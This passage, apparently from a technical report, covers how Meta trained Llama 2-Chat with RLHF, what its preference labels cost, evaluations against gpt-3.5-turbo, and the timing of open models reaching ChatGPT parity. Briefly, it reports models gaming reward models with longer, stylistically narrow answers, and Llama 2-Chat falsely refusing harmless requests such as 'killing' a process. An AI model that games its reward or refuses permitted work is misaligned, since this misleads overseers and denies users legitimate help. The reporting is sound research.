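Meta used the growing pile of comparisons to train five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Until the fourth it relied only on rejection sampling fine-tuning. For each prompt *x*, the latest chat model writes *K* answers, and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} r(x, y_k)$$

The developers then train the model to reproduce *y*\*, as they would on a human demonstration. PPO instead draws one answer per prompt and updates the model immediately, so the next answer comes from a slightly different model. Rejection sampling tries more answers per prompt, but PPO can build on its own improvements within a single run. Repeating rejection sampling over several model versions gives it some of the same advantage.

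Touvron and colleagues don't explain why they began with rejection sampling, but it is much easier to run than PPO. Generating answers, scoring them and training on the best ones can be three separate jobs, so the program never needs four networks at once, as PPO does. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert calls it probably the simpler starting point and a gentler way to use a reward model. Meta could also reuse the best answers. It ran rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on that model's answers. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models are therefore partly imitations of a larger model, though one from the same company.

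The method helps only if the *K* answers differ. Raising the temperature makes them more varied, but raising it too far makes them worse. For an RLHF version of the model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers. It shifted as training progressed, so the team had to keep readjusting it.

The third version, V3, got worse at some things, such as writing poems with rhyming lines. Each version up to and including V3 learned only from answers by the version before it. According to the paper, every new version also started again from the base model. A skill that rarely appeared in V2's winning answers therefore had little chance of reaching V3, even if V1 had been good at it.

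Meta responded by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues write that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. They had noticed the decline only by reading the model's output. A replicator could easily repeat the mistake, because the reward model's scores kept rising while the poems got worse.

After the fourth version, Meta ran PPO on top of the model that came out of rejection sampling. Each run lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers, or about 102,000 to 205,000 answers in total, which is about the size of the runs in DeepSpeed-Chat's published examples. At 330 seconds per iteration, a run took 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. Like the DeepSpeed team, Meta had trouble with slow generation. Its generation ran about 20 times slower until the program gathered the weights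 on each machine beforehand.

The team added a technique called Ghost Attention because early versions of the chat model forgot standing instructions, such as "act as Napoleon", after a few turns. The technique attaches the instruction to every user message and has the latest model answer. It then deletes the instruction from all messages but the first and trains the model on the result. In a test with personas and hobbies, the model without Ghost Attention recalled the instruction 10% of the time at the fourth turn and never at the sixth. With Ghost Attention, it recalled the instruction every time through the twentieth turn, the last one tested.

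### The price of the labels

Meta didn't publish what it paid for the preference data, but Lambert estimates about $8 million based on vendors' market rates. The summary near the top of his Interconnects post on the release says about $25 million, which appears to be left over from before a correction. The body of the post has "$8million+" in place of a crossed-out $20 million. In his follow-up, Lambert explains that he had overlooked the difference between prompts and turns, since a conversation has about four turns.

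Even the corrected number is rough. The note at the top of the first post gives the error as a factor of two, but a factor of four would have reduced $20 million to $5 million. The average cost per comparison would be $5.64 at a total of $8 million and $17.63 at $25 million. Lambert estimated that the entire project cost between $20 million and $45 million.

Even the lower estimate is about as much as the cost of computing for the base model. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 1.72 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.9 million to rent at around $4 per GPU-hour, the price implied by DeepSpeed-Chat's figures. RLHF takes little computation compared with pretraining, as in OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, but including the cost of labelers makes the two similarly expensive.

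RLHF of this kind required staff as well as money. Lambert guessed that one to three people could release a good instruction-tuned model but RLHF needed at least six to ten, partly because someone has to manage the contracts and the outside companies. Candidates for the labeling work had to pass four tests, one of which required them to agree with the Meta team on more than 26 of 31 judgments. In January 2024, a year after Meta began, Lambert told Latent Space that there was still little RLHF on this scale at open research groups.

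### Testing the claim of parity with ChatGPT

Meta's main evidence is a human evaluation against the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. For each prompt, three raters compared two answers without knowing which model had written them, using a seven-point scale from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better". The prompts were 1,917 single questions and 2,256 conversations. In the conversations, raters judged only the last answer.

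The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of its comparisons with gpt-3.5-turbo, tied 31.5%, and lost 32.5%. With ties split equally, it scores 51.75%, equivalent to a lead of about 12 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. If each of the 4,173 prompts counts as one independent verdict, the margin of error is about 1.25 percentage points, so the result is just above an even chance. This study is much more reliable than OpenAssistant's, which used 22 prompts.

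The model that wrote a conversation's earlier turns tends to have an advantage in continuing it. To make the comparison fairer, Meta had labelers create the multi-turn prompts in four ways: by talking to ChatGPT, talking to Llama 2-Chat, alternating between the two, and picking the better of their answers at each turn.

The system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the conversation, affected the result more than chance did. Meta first gave Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT the same prompt, which told them to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful content. When Meta repeated the test without the system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single questions. If the share of ties stayed the same, its overall score would have been almost 60%.

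To its credit, Meta used the less flattering figure as its headline result. But the difference shows that parity in this study depended on a setting the developers chose. Llama 2-Chat may also have been at a disadvantage, because Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that the model was better without its system prompt. The paper doesn't report testing it that way against ChatGPT.

The choice of prompts had at least as much influence. They covered factual questions, writing, help with language, recommendations and dialogue. According to Touvron and colleagues, the set contained no coding or reasoning prompts, but one sample prompt in the appendix is labeled "Reasoning" and asks about removing 35% of 60 jelly beans, so the set probably included a few. Coding was Llama 2's best-known weakness, and its base model scored well below GPT-3.5 on a programming test.

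Llama 2-Chat's lead of 1.75 percentage points was so small that weak results on coding prompts could erase it. Suppose it would have scored 30% against gpt-3.5-turbo on those prompts. If they had made up 8% of the test, its overall score would have dropped to 50%. Many people used ChatGPT for programming, so a model that matched it only on other tasks was not yet a full replacement. Lambert wrote in his post that Llama 2-Chat was the first open model to convince him it was on ChatGPT's level, "except in coding".

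Agreement among the raters was moderate. Touvron and colleagues measured it with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were compared, and was near the bottom of that range for ChatGPT.

Low agreement among raters is a particular problem for a claim of parity, because random votes pull any result toward 50% and can make unequal models look equal. If 30% of the votes had been random, a true score of 60% would have come out as 57%. But Meta's raters clearly weren't guessing, since they preferred the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat in more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon models of similar size. Their low agreement in the ChatGPT comparison probably reflects pairs of answers that were often about equally good.

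Llama 2-Chat got better ratings than ChatGPT on factual questions, but Touvron and colleagues noticed cases where both answers were correct and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. They warn against taking the better ratings as evidence that it makes up fewer facts. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are both true and informative, ChatGPT scored 78.5% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 64.1%.

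Answer length may also have affected the results. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens between the first and last batches of comparisons. Meta found no trend in the win rate as the combined length of prompt and answer increased, but this leaves open whether raters preferred the longer of the two answers they were comparing.

Meta also had its reward models and GPT-4 compare the two assistants, on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts:

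| Judge | Result for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 52.6% of comparisons that weren't ties |
| Meta's reward models | Above 50% on both helpfulness and safety after V3 |
| GPT-4 | Above 60% for the latest version |

The reward models' scores are the weakest evidence, because Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat to score highly with these models, or with earlier ones built from much the same data, and nobody had trained ChatGPT to do so. A win rate above 50% shows that the training worked as intended. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They checked for it by comparing their scores with human ratings and with those of another reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence.

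GPT-4 rated Llama 2-Chat lower than Meta's reward models did, but higher than people did. If GPT-4's only bias were toward answers that sound like an OpenAI model's, it should have rated Llama 2-Chat lower than people did. The gap may come from GPT-4's known preference for long answers, or from the different prompts in the automatic tests, a much larger share of which were about safety. A project that relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported a clear win for Llama 2-Chat, although human raters saw a near tie.

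Users soon found that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" a computer process. Scialom named excessive caution as one of the two main complaints after the release, along with poor code. Meta had measured false refusals at about 0.05% on its ordinary helpfulness prompts. On 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, the rate reached 27%, according to Interconnects, which took the figure from the paper's appendix. The human evaluation was poorly suited to catching this fault because its prompts excluded coding and so would rarely include a question about killing a process. The raters' instructions, which asked for the more helpful answer "while also being safe and honest", may also have made them more tolerant of caution than the public was.

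On everyday requests that don't involve code, then, Meta's own evaluation is good supporting evidence of an even contest.

### What Meta released and withheld

| Part of the recipe | Available to the public |
|---|---|
| Base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Yes, through an application form |
| Base and chat models with 34 billion parameters | No |
| Description of the training procedure | Yes, including many settings |
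| Code | Examples for running the models, but not Meta's training libraries |
| Pretraining data | No, described only as coming from publicly available sources |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | No |
| Reward models | No |

Llama 2-Chat is therefore open-weight rather than fully open. Its license allowed commercial use, which LLaMA's had not, except by companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released. Companies also had to follow Meta's rules on acceptable use. Lambert had called the model open-source in the title of his post, but removed the word a day later.

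The paper says Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it lacked time for red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Scialom added that the model had done worse than the others in the safety evaluation, and that the team didn't know whether the training or the test was at fault. Finding out might have taken another one to three weeks. Meta preferred to release the other models without waiting, so its caution about safety delayed the project very little.

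The missing reward models and comparisons mattered more to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. Outsiders could run the finished assistant, train it further, and follow Meta's account step by step with a base model they now had. But they couldn't reproduce the RLHF stages without buying their own comparisons, and Meta's would have been only partly suitable for a different model anyway.

Meta gave no reason for withholding the comparisons. According to Lambert, vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, so Meta may not have been free to release them. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

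## Months from ChatGPT to parity on a common yardstick

Public voters liked Llama 2-Chat less than Meta's own raters did. On 7 December 2023, its largest version had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1069, compared with 1112 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Those ratings imply that Llama 2-Chat would win about 44% of the time. The first open-weight model to pass gpt-3.5-turbo in a dated snapshot of the leaderboard was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which Mistral released 12.4 months after ChatGPT. Fully open models took about twice as long, and the evidence for them is weaker.

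### Ratings beside gpt-3.5-turbo's

| Effort | Release | Months from ChatGPT | Openness | Snapshot | Rating | gpt-3.5-turbo | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 14 March 2023 | 3.4 | Open-weight | 19 June 2023 | 905 | 1130 | 21% |
| ColossalChat | 29 March 2023 | 3.9 | Open-weight | – | Not rated | – | – |
| Koala-13B | 3 April 2023 | 4.1 | Open-weight, partly imitation | 19 June 2023 | 992 | 1130 | 31% |
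| StackLLaMA | 5 April 2023 | 4.1 | Adapter weights | – | Not rated | – | – |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | 15 April 2023 | 4.5 | Close to fully open | November 2023 | 890 | 1109 | 22% |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | By 23 April 2023 | 4.7 at most | Code only | – | Not rated | – | – |
| StableVicuna | 28 April 2023 | 4.9 | Open-weight, partly imitation | – | Not rated | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B | By 28 April 2023 | 4.9 at most | Open-weight, imitation | 19 June 2023 | 1061 | 1130 | 40% |
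| Guanaco-33B | May 2023 | 5 to 6 | Open-weight | 19 June 2023 | 1065 | 1130 | 41% |
| Vicuna-33B | Late June 2023 | About 7 | Open-weight, imitation | 7 December 2023 | 1093 | 1112 | 47% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 18 July 2023 | 7.6 | Open-weight | 7 December 2023 | 1069 | 1112 | 44% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | November 2023 | 11 to 12 | Open-weight | 7 December 2023 | 1105 | 1112 | 49% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | By 30 November 2023 | 12 at most | Open-weight | 7 December 2023 | 1102 | 1112 | 49% |
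| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 11 December 2023 | 12.4 | Open-weight | 22 December 2023 | 1121 | 1117 | 51% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | By 27 May 2024 | 17.9 at most | Fully open | 27 May 2024 | 1015 | 1102 | 38% |

The June ratings come from LMSYS, and the 7 December ratings come from Chiang and colleagues. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 22 December leaderboard, and the benchmark paper *MixEval* (2024) lists the May 2024 ratings. For both December snapshots, the table uses the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

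Some release dates are only the latest possible dates. Vicuna-13B, for example, must have existed by 28 April 2023 because StableVicuna was built on it. The months for Guanaco and Tulu 2 come from a copy of the Arena's model list that gblazex posted in February 2024 (*Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*). Its date column is headed "Knowledge cutoff date" but seems to give the release month for most open models. It is wrong for at least Vicuna-33B, which it dates to August 2023 although LMSYS released the weights in June.

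The last column applies the Arena's formula to the difference in ratings. Llama 2-Chat was 43 points behind gpt-3.5-turbo, so its expected win rate was

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{43/400}} = \frac{1}{1+1.281} = 43.8\%$$

Mixtral was 4 points ahead, so the exponent is negative:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-4/400}} = \frac{1}{1+0.977} = 50.6\%$$

Chen and colleagues calculated their ratings by counting a vote that both answers were bad as a tie, which gives each model half a win. Two models can therefore be at parity partly because voters disliked both models' answers.

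The Arena calculates each model's rating from its results against all its opponents, so the expected win rate between two models can differ noticeably from the results of their direct matches. On 8 May 2023, GPT-4 was 119 points ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 66%. Yet GPT-4 had won 79% of their direct matches that didn't end in a tie, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). Leaving out ties explains part of the difference, because ties pull a score toward 50%. The ratings were also less reliable then, because the whole site had only 13,000 votes, compared with over 130,000 by December.

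The overall rating can also underrate a model with a particular audience. ChatGLM-6B, which its developers trained on Chinese and English, did better in non-English conversations, so its 21% probably understates how well it would have done with Chinese users.

The projects marked "not rated" are missing from the February 2024 list of 78 models. The list does include OpenAssistant's larger assistant, built on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, but LMSYS gave it only a grade from GPT-4 and no rating from voters. It was much better than the Pythia model that voters did rate, scoring 6.41 on MT-Bench compared with 4.32. Guanaco-33B scored 6.53 and had an expected win rate of 41%, so the larger OpenAssistant model might have reached close to 40%.

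### Developers' claims and public votes

Five projects made a claim about ChatGPT that can be set against the votes:

| Effort | Developer's claim | Expected win rate from public votes |
|---|---|---|
| ColossalChat | "Comparable" results, supported by a few sample outputs | Not rated |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | 48.6% against gpt-3.5-turbo, from 22 prompts | 22% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 51.75% against gpt-3.5-turbo, from 4,173 prompts | 44% |
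| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on the Arena's own ratings | 51% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on academic benchmarks | None cited |

StackLLaMA and DeepSpeed-Chat aren't in this table because their developers made no such comparison.

Llama 2-Chat is the most informative case, because Meta's evaluation was large and careful and still came out almost 8 percentage points higher than the public votes. Chance can't explain much of this gap, since the margin of error was about 1.25 points in Meta's study and, by a similar calculation, roughly the same for Llama 2-Chat's 8,659 votes on the Arena. The version of gpt-3.5-turbo doesn't explain it either. Meta compared its model with the March version, and against that version's December rating of 1106, Llama 2-Chat's expected win rate rises only to 45%.

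Most of the difference must therefore come from the prompts, the raters or the settings. Meta's prompts left out coding, while Arena visitors could ask for code and vote against needless refusals. These two differences probably mattered most, though nobody seems to have tested this by rerunning Meta's study with the Arena's prompts.

### The first open-weight model to catch up

| Snapshot | gpt-3.5-turbo | Highest-rated open-weight model | Its rating | Expected win rate |
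|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | 1155 | Vicuna-13B | 1083 | 40% |
| 19 June 2023 | 1130 | Guanaco-33B | 1065 | 41% |
| November 2023 | 1109 | WizardLM-70B | 1096 | 48% |
| 7 December 2023 | 1112 | Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1105 | 49% |
| 22 December 2023 | 1117 | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1121 | 51% |

Open models closed most of the gap earlier than these snapshots suggest, because votes arrive after a release. LMSYS published the weights of Vicuna-33B in late June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT, and voters later put it at 47% to 48%. Open models took another five months to gain the last three percentage points. LMSYS developed Vicuna and ran the Arena, but the votes were blind. Vicuna-33B was trained on conversations that users had with ChatGPT, so its release is much better evidence of how soon an open model could nearly match ChatGPT's answers than of how soon anyone could repeat its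 training.

In November, two more models came too close to gpt-3.5-turbo to be distinguished from it by the votes. They were Tulu-2-DPO-70B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, and Yi-34B-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Tulu 2's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO. Tulu 2 had 2,922 votes on 7 December, which gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 rating points, if each vote is an independent coin toss between equal models. Including the uncertainty in gpt-3.5-turbo's own rating raises the margin to about 14 points. Tulu 2 was 7 points behind and Yi was 10 points behind, so neither gap was clearly real. Vicuna-33B had many more votes, which reduces its margin to about 8 points, so its 19-point gap was probably real.

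Mixtral arrived a few days later. According to Willison's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), Mistral posted a download link without explanation on 8 December and a full description three days later. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) reports that the Instruct version, which is trained as an assistant, came with the description, so its release date is 11 December. AI News' *Mixtral-Instruct beats Gemini Pro (and matches GPT3.5)* (2023) dates its first Arena ranking to 15 December or shortly before. The Decoder described it as tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo early in the voting, and a week later it was 4 points ahead.

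Mixtral's four-point lead was very small. Even if gpt-3.5-turbo's rating were exact, Mixtral would have needed about 29,000 votes to show that the lead wasn't luck. It can't have come close in its first two weeks, since the whole site had collected only about 25,000 votes on its nine new models in November. Mixtral was also the highest of several open models with ratings close to gpt-3.5-turbo's, and the highest is more likely than the others to have been lucky. But it was still just ahead when The Decoder checked on 9 January 2024. The most defensible reading is that open-weight models reached parity between November and December 2023, and that Mixtral was the first with a rating above gpt-3.5-turbo's.

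Jiang and colleagues claimed more than this evidence supports. They called Mixtral the best open-weight model "by a large margin", but its 11-point lead over Tulu 2 and Yi corresponds to an expected win rate of 52%. On MT-Bench, they compared Mixtral with the weaker November version of gpt-3.5-turbo, which scored 8.32 to Mixtral's 8.30. The evidence was stronger on academic benchmarks, where Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 on five of the six they compared. The largest difference was on MBPP, a test of short programs, where Mixtral scored 60.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%.

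Other benchmarks put parity much later. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, averaged scores on four tests, after rescaling each so that the best result of the period was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. By this measure, open models did not catch up until July 2024, 19 to 20 months after ChatGPT's release, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. That is well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, so an open model outside the comparison may have reached parity sooner. Still, the difference of more than half a year shows that a model can please voters before it can match ChatGPT on harder tests.

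By then OpenAI had better models than ChatGPT's original one. Its best, GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 1243 on 22 December 2023, so Mixtral would have won only about a third of its matches against it.

### Fully open models

Mixtral's developers released its weights but not its training data. In May 2024, Ai2's fully open OLMo-7B-Instruct was still 87 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its small size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is about as small, was 51 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same snapshot.

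On 13 March 2025, 27.4 months after ChatGPT's release, Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* announced the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of academic benchmarks. Ai2 released the weights, code, pretraining data and data for every later training stage, so the model meets the strictest standard of openness.

The date is uncertain. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, wrote in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI* that the milestone had taken so long that he had forgotten about it as a target, and that he noticed it while looking through the new model's results. He adds in a footnote that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had already reached it the previous autumn. Ai2 released that model in November 2024, so the lag on benchmarks would be 23 to 24 months.

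The comparisons also used different versions of GPT-3.5. Lambert specifies that OLMo 2 beat the last version, whereas Mixtral matched the June 2023 version. Benchmark averages are also sensitive to details that have little to do with ability. Ai2 warns that formatting problems caused large drops on some tests for some of the other models it compared, including GPT-4o mini, a newer OpenAI model that OLMo 2 also beat.

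Ai2's announcement cites no blind comparisons by people, so it can't be used to date parity in the sense used for Mixtral. Parity by public vote could have come before or after March 2025. Benchmarks and votes can rank models in opposite orders. On *MixEval*'s main benchmark, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.0, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 79.7, even though voters clearly preferred Llama. If voters treated OLMo 2 the same way, one of its smaller versions may have reached parity in votes before any version reached it on benchmarks.

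OLMo 2's training also differed from ChatGPT's. It used supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. OLMo 2 is a fully open assistant of about ChatGPT's quality, but it does not replicate ChatGPT's RLHF.

### Other start dates and other versions of the target

| Standard | Effort | Months from ChatGPT | From the InstructGPT paper | From gpt-3.5-turbo's release |
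|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for all three stages | Colossal-AI | 2.5 | About 11 | Already public |
| Assistant from a documented pipeline | StackLLaMA | 4.1 | About 13 | 1.1 |
| Parity according to the developer's raters | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 7.6 | About 16 | 4.6 |
| Parity in public votes | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 12.4 | About 21 | 9.3 |
| Fully open, parity on benchmarks | OLMo 2 32B | 27.4 | About 36 | 24.4 |

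Moving the start date changes every lag by the same number of months, but it also changes the ratios between them. Parity in public votes took five times as long as working code when counted from ChatGPT, but less than twice as long when counted from the InstructGPT paper. The ten months between Colossal-AI's code and Mixtral don't depend on the start date, and they are a better measure of how much work remained once the code was public.

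The choice between the March and June versions of gpt-3.5-turbo matters less. On 22 December 2023 the March version was rated 1105, 5 points below Tulu 2 and Yi. Using it as the target moves parity to their release in November, 11 to 12 months after ChatGPT. Using the weaker November version could shorten the lag much more. If it had been rated 19 points below the June version, for example, Vicuna-33B would have matched it, which would put parity at about seven months.

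The date when Llama 2-Chat reached parity with ChatGPT depends more on who judges. Meta's raters judged it at parity 7.6 months after ChatGPT's release, while public voters still rated it clearly behind five months after Llama 2-Chat's own release. If OpenAssistant's withdrawn claim of parity were counted, the lag according to developers' own evaluations would fall to 4.5 months.

### Open-weight lags in 2025 and 2026

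Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones are mostly between three and ten months:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
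| Barry | Cybersecurity ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of benchmarks, best open-weight model | 3 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute, put the gap in October 2025 at about 7 points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports a slightly larger gap for early 2026. The three-month average covers all of 2023, when open projects were still trying to match ChatGPT, so it can't describe every model's wait. It averages over many days and tests, while the 12.4 months for Mixtral is the time taken to reach one particular standard.

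The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have prepared for the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. One likely reason is that public questions leak into training data or guide developers' choices. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also found a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks than Epoch's general index shows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from measurements by the evaluator METR. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert writes that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

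*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or higher score. The same method can be applied to 2023. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because an open model's lag grows every day until a better open model replaces it.

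The same method gives Mixtral a lag of about nine months. Its rating of 1121 was above every version of gpt-3.5-turbo but below GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023, 272 days before Mixtral Instruct. This lag is four times Kimi's at release and about one and a half times Ergo's. The comparison is rough because Raschka uses benchmark scores and Mixtral's rating comes from votes. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

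These shorter lags apply to downloadable weights. In March 2025 Lambert estimated that fully open models were about 18 months behind proprietary ones, and that the gap had stayed fairly steady. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

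## Testing whether the algorithm or the preference data was the bottleneck

Preference data held open projects back more than the algorithm did. In the most careful experiment on this question, replacing PPO with a much simpler algorithm lowered a model's average score by less than one point, while replacing Anthropic's public comparisons with a newer dataset labeled by GPT-4 raised it by about three. Because GPT-4 belongs to OpenAI, it is debatable whether open projects solved their data problem themselves.

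The ideal test would change one ingredient, hold the others fixed, and measure how much of the gap to ChatGPT closes. No one ran anything close to this in 2023. OpenAssistant and Meta used different base models, demonstrations, comparisons and reward models, so nobody can trace the difference between their assistants to any one of these. Researchers did run experiments that isolate a single ingredient, but mostly on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they measured the effects in test points rather than months of delay. An ingredient causes delay only if it matters and is hard to get, so release dates are also evidence.

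If the reward model is poor, even a flawless PPO implementation will produce little improvement, and the team may wrongly blame the algorithm.

### What PPO added over simpler methods

OpenAI's products gave an early reason to doubt that PPO was essential. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's paid instruct series trained with PPO, and that its predecessor already worked very well without it.

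Dubois and colleagues, a team at Stanford, then compared PPO with simpler methods. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, screened for agreement with the team's own judgments, chose the better answer in each pair. These labels cost about $3,000 in total. Every method listed after the second row of the table started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same labels. Crowdworkers then compared each resulting model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

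| Method | Use of the comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tune on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% |
| Expert iteration | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1024 | Draw 1,024 answers to each question and show the one with the highest reward | 50.7% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against the reward model | 55.1% |

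Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and PPO added another 11 points. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so PPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is clear, but its lead over best-of-1024 could be due to chance. Best-of-1024 achieved about 60% of PPO's gain without reinforcement learning, although generating 1,024 answers to every question is impractical for a public chatbot. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Meta relied on for most of Llama 2-Chat's versions, gained almost nothing in this test. Meta repeated it over several rounds with new comparisons, which may be why it worked better for Meta.

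Part of PPO's gain came from longer answers. The average answer grew from 278 characters to 637 (the paper has "tokens" for the second number, apparently by mistake), and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. Length also explains why the small PPO model seemed to match ChatGPT within six months of ChatGPT's release. In the crowdworkers' comparisons with text-davinci-003, the PPO model had a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT had 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues don't claim to have matched ChatGPT, which they had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%.

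*AlpacaFarm* shows that a university group could train a model with PPO by May 2023. Training with most of the paper's methods took less than two hours on a machine with eight A100s.

### Making PPO stable

Many groups had more trouble with PPO than this. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a July 2023 report from Fudan University and ByteDance, Zheng, Dou and colleagues describe how a plain version of PPO failed. The reward kept rising and the training loss settled as it should, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The model had learned a narrow style of longer, more predictable answers that the reward model scored too highly. Because the usual curves did not reveal this failure, Zheng and colleagues recommend also tracking the length of the answers, how predictable the text is under the model that wrote it, and how far that model has drifted from the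 starting model.

Zheng and colleagues' stable version, PPO-max, combines several known fixes. It rescales the rewards and cuts off extreme values, trains the value function before the main run, and mixes in pretraining text as InstructGPT did. The most important fix was the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They gave it a weight of 0.05 and found it critical for long runs, whereas Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Someone copying the published recipes in early 2023 could easily have set this penalty far too low.

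The team used PPO-max to train an English assistant from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On prompts that test harmlessness, people preferred it to the supervised model 62% of the time and the reverse 5% of the time. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. Counting each tie as half a win, the PPO model scored about 79% on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness. The team also had GPT-4 compare each model with the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo, on harmlessness only. The supervised model lost 45% of these comparisons and the PPO model lost 24%.

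These tests compare PPO-max with supervised fine-tuning, not with plain PPO, so they don't show how much quality other groups lost to instability. But they show that a working version of PPO was public by July 2023, almost five months before an open-weight model first passed gpt-3.5-turbo in the votes. Instability can explain some of the delay before that July, but much less of the delay afterward.

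Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model's quality limits how good the final assistant can be, which makes data the more basic problem. They had about 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons in English and paid professionals for 39,000 in Chinese, which they acknowledge was arguably too few to evaluate the reward model thoroughly. However, accuracy didn't fully measure the reward model's quality. After 200 training steps it was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the earlier version.

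### How DPO avoids reinforcement learning

By the time PPO-max appeared, there was a way to avoid PPO altogether. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. It starts from the same goal as InstructGPT's last stage, reward minus the drift penalty. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

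In other words, the ideal model raises the probability of each answer according to its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

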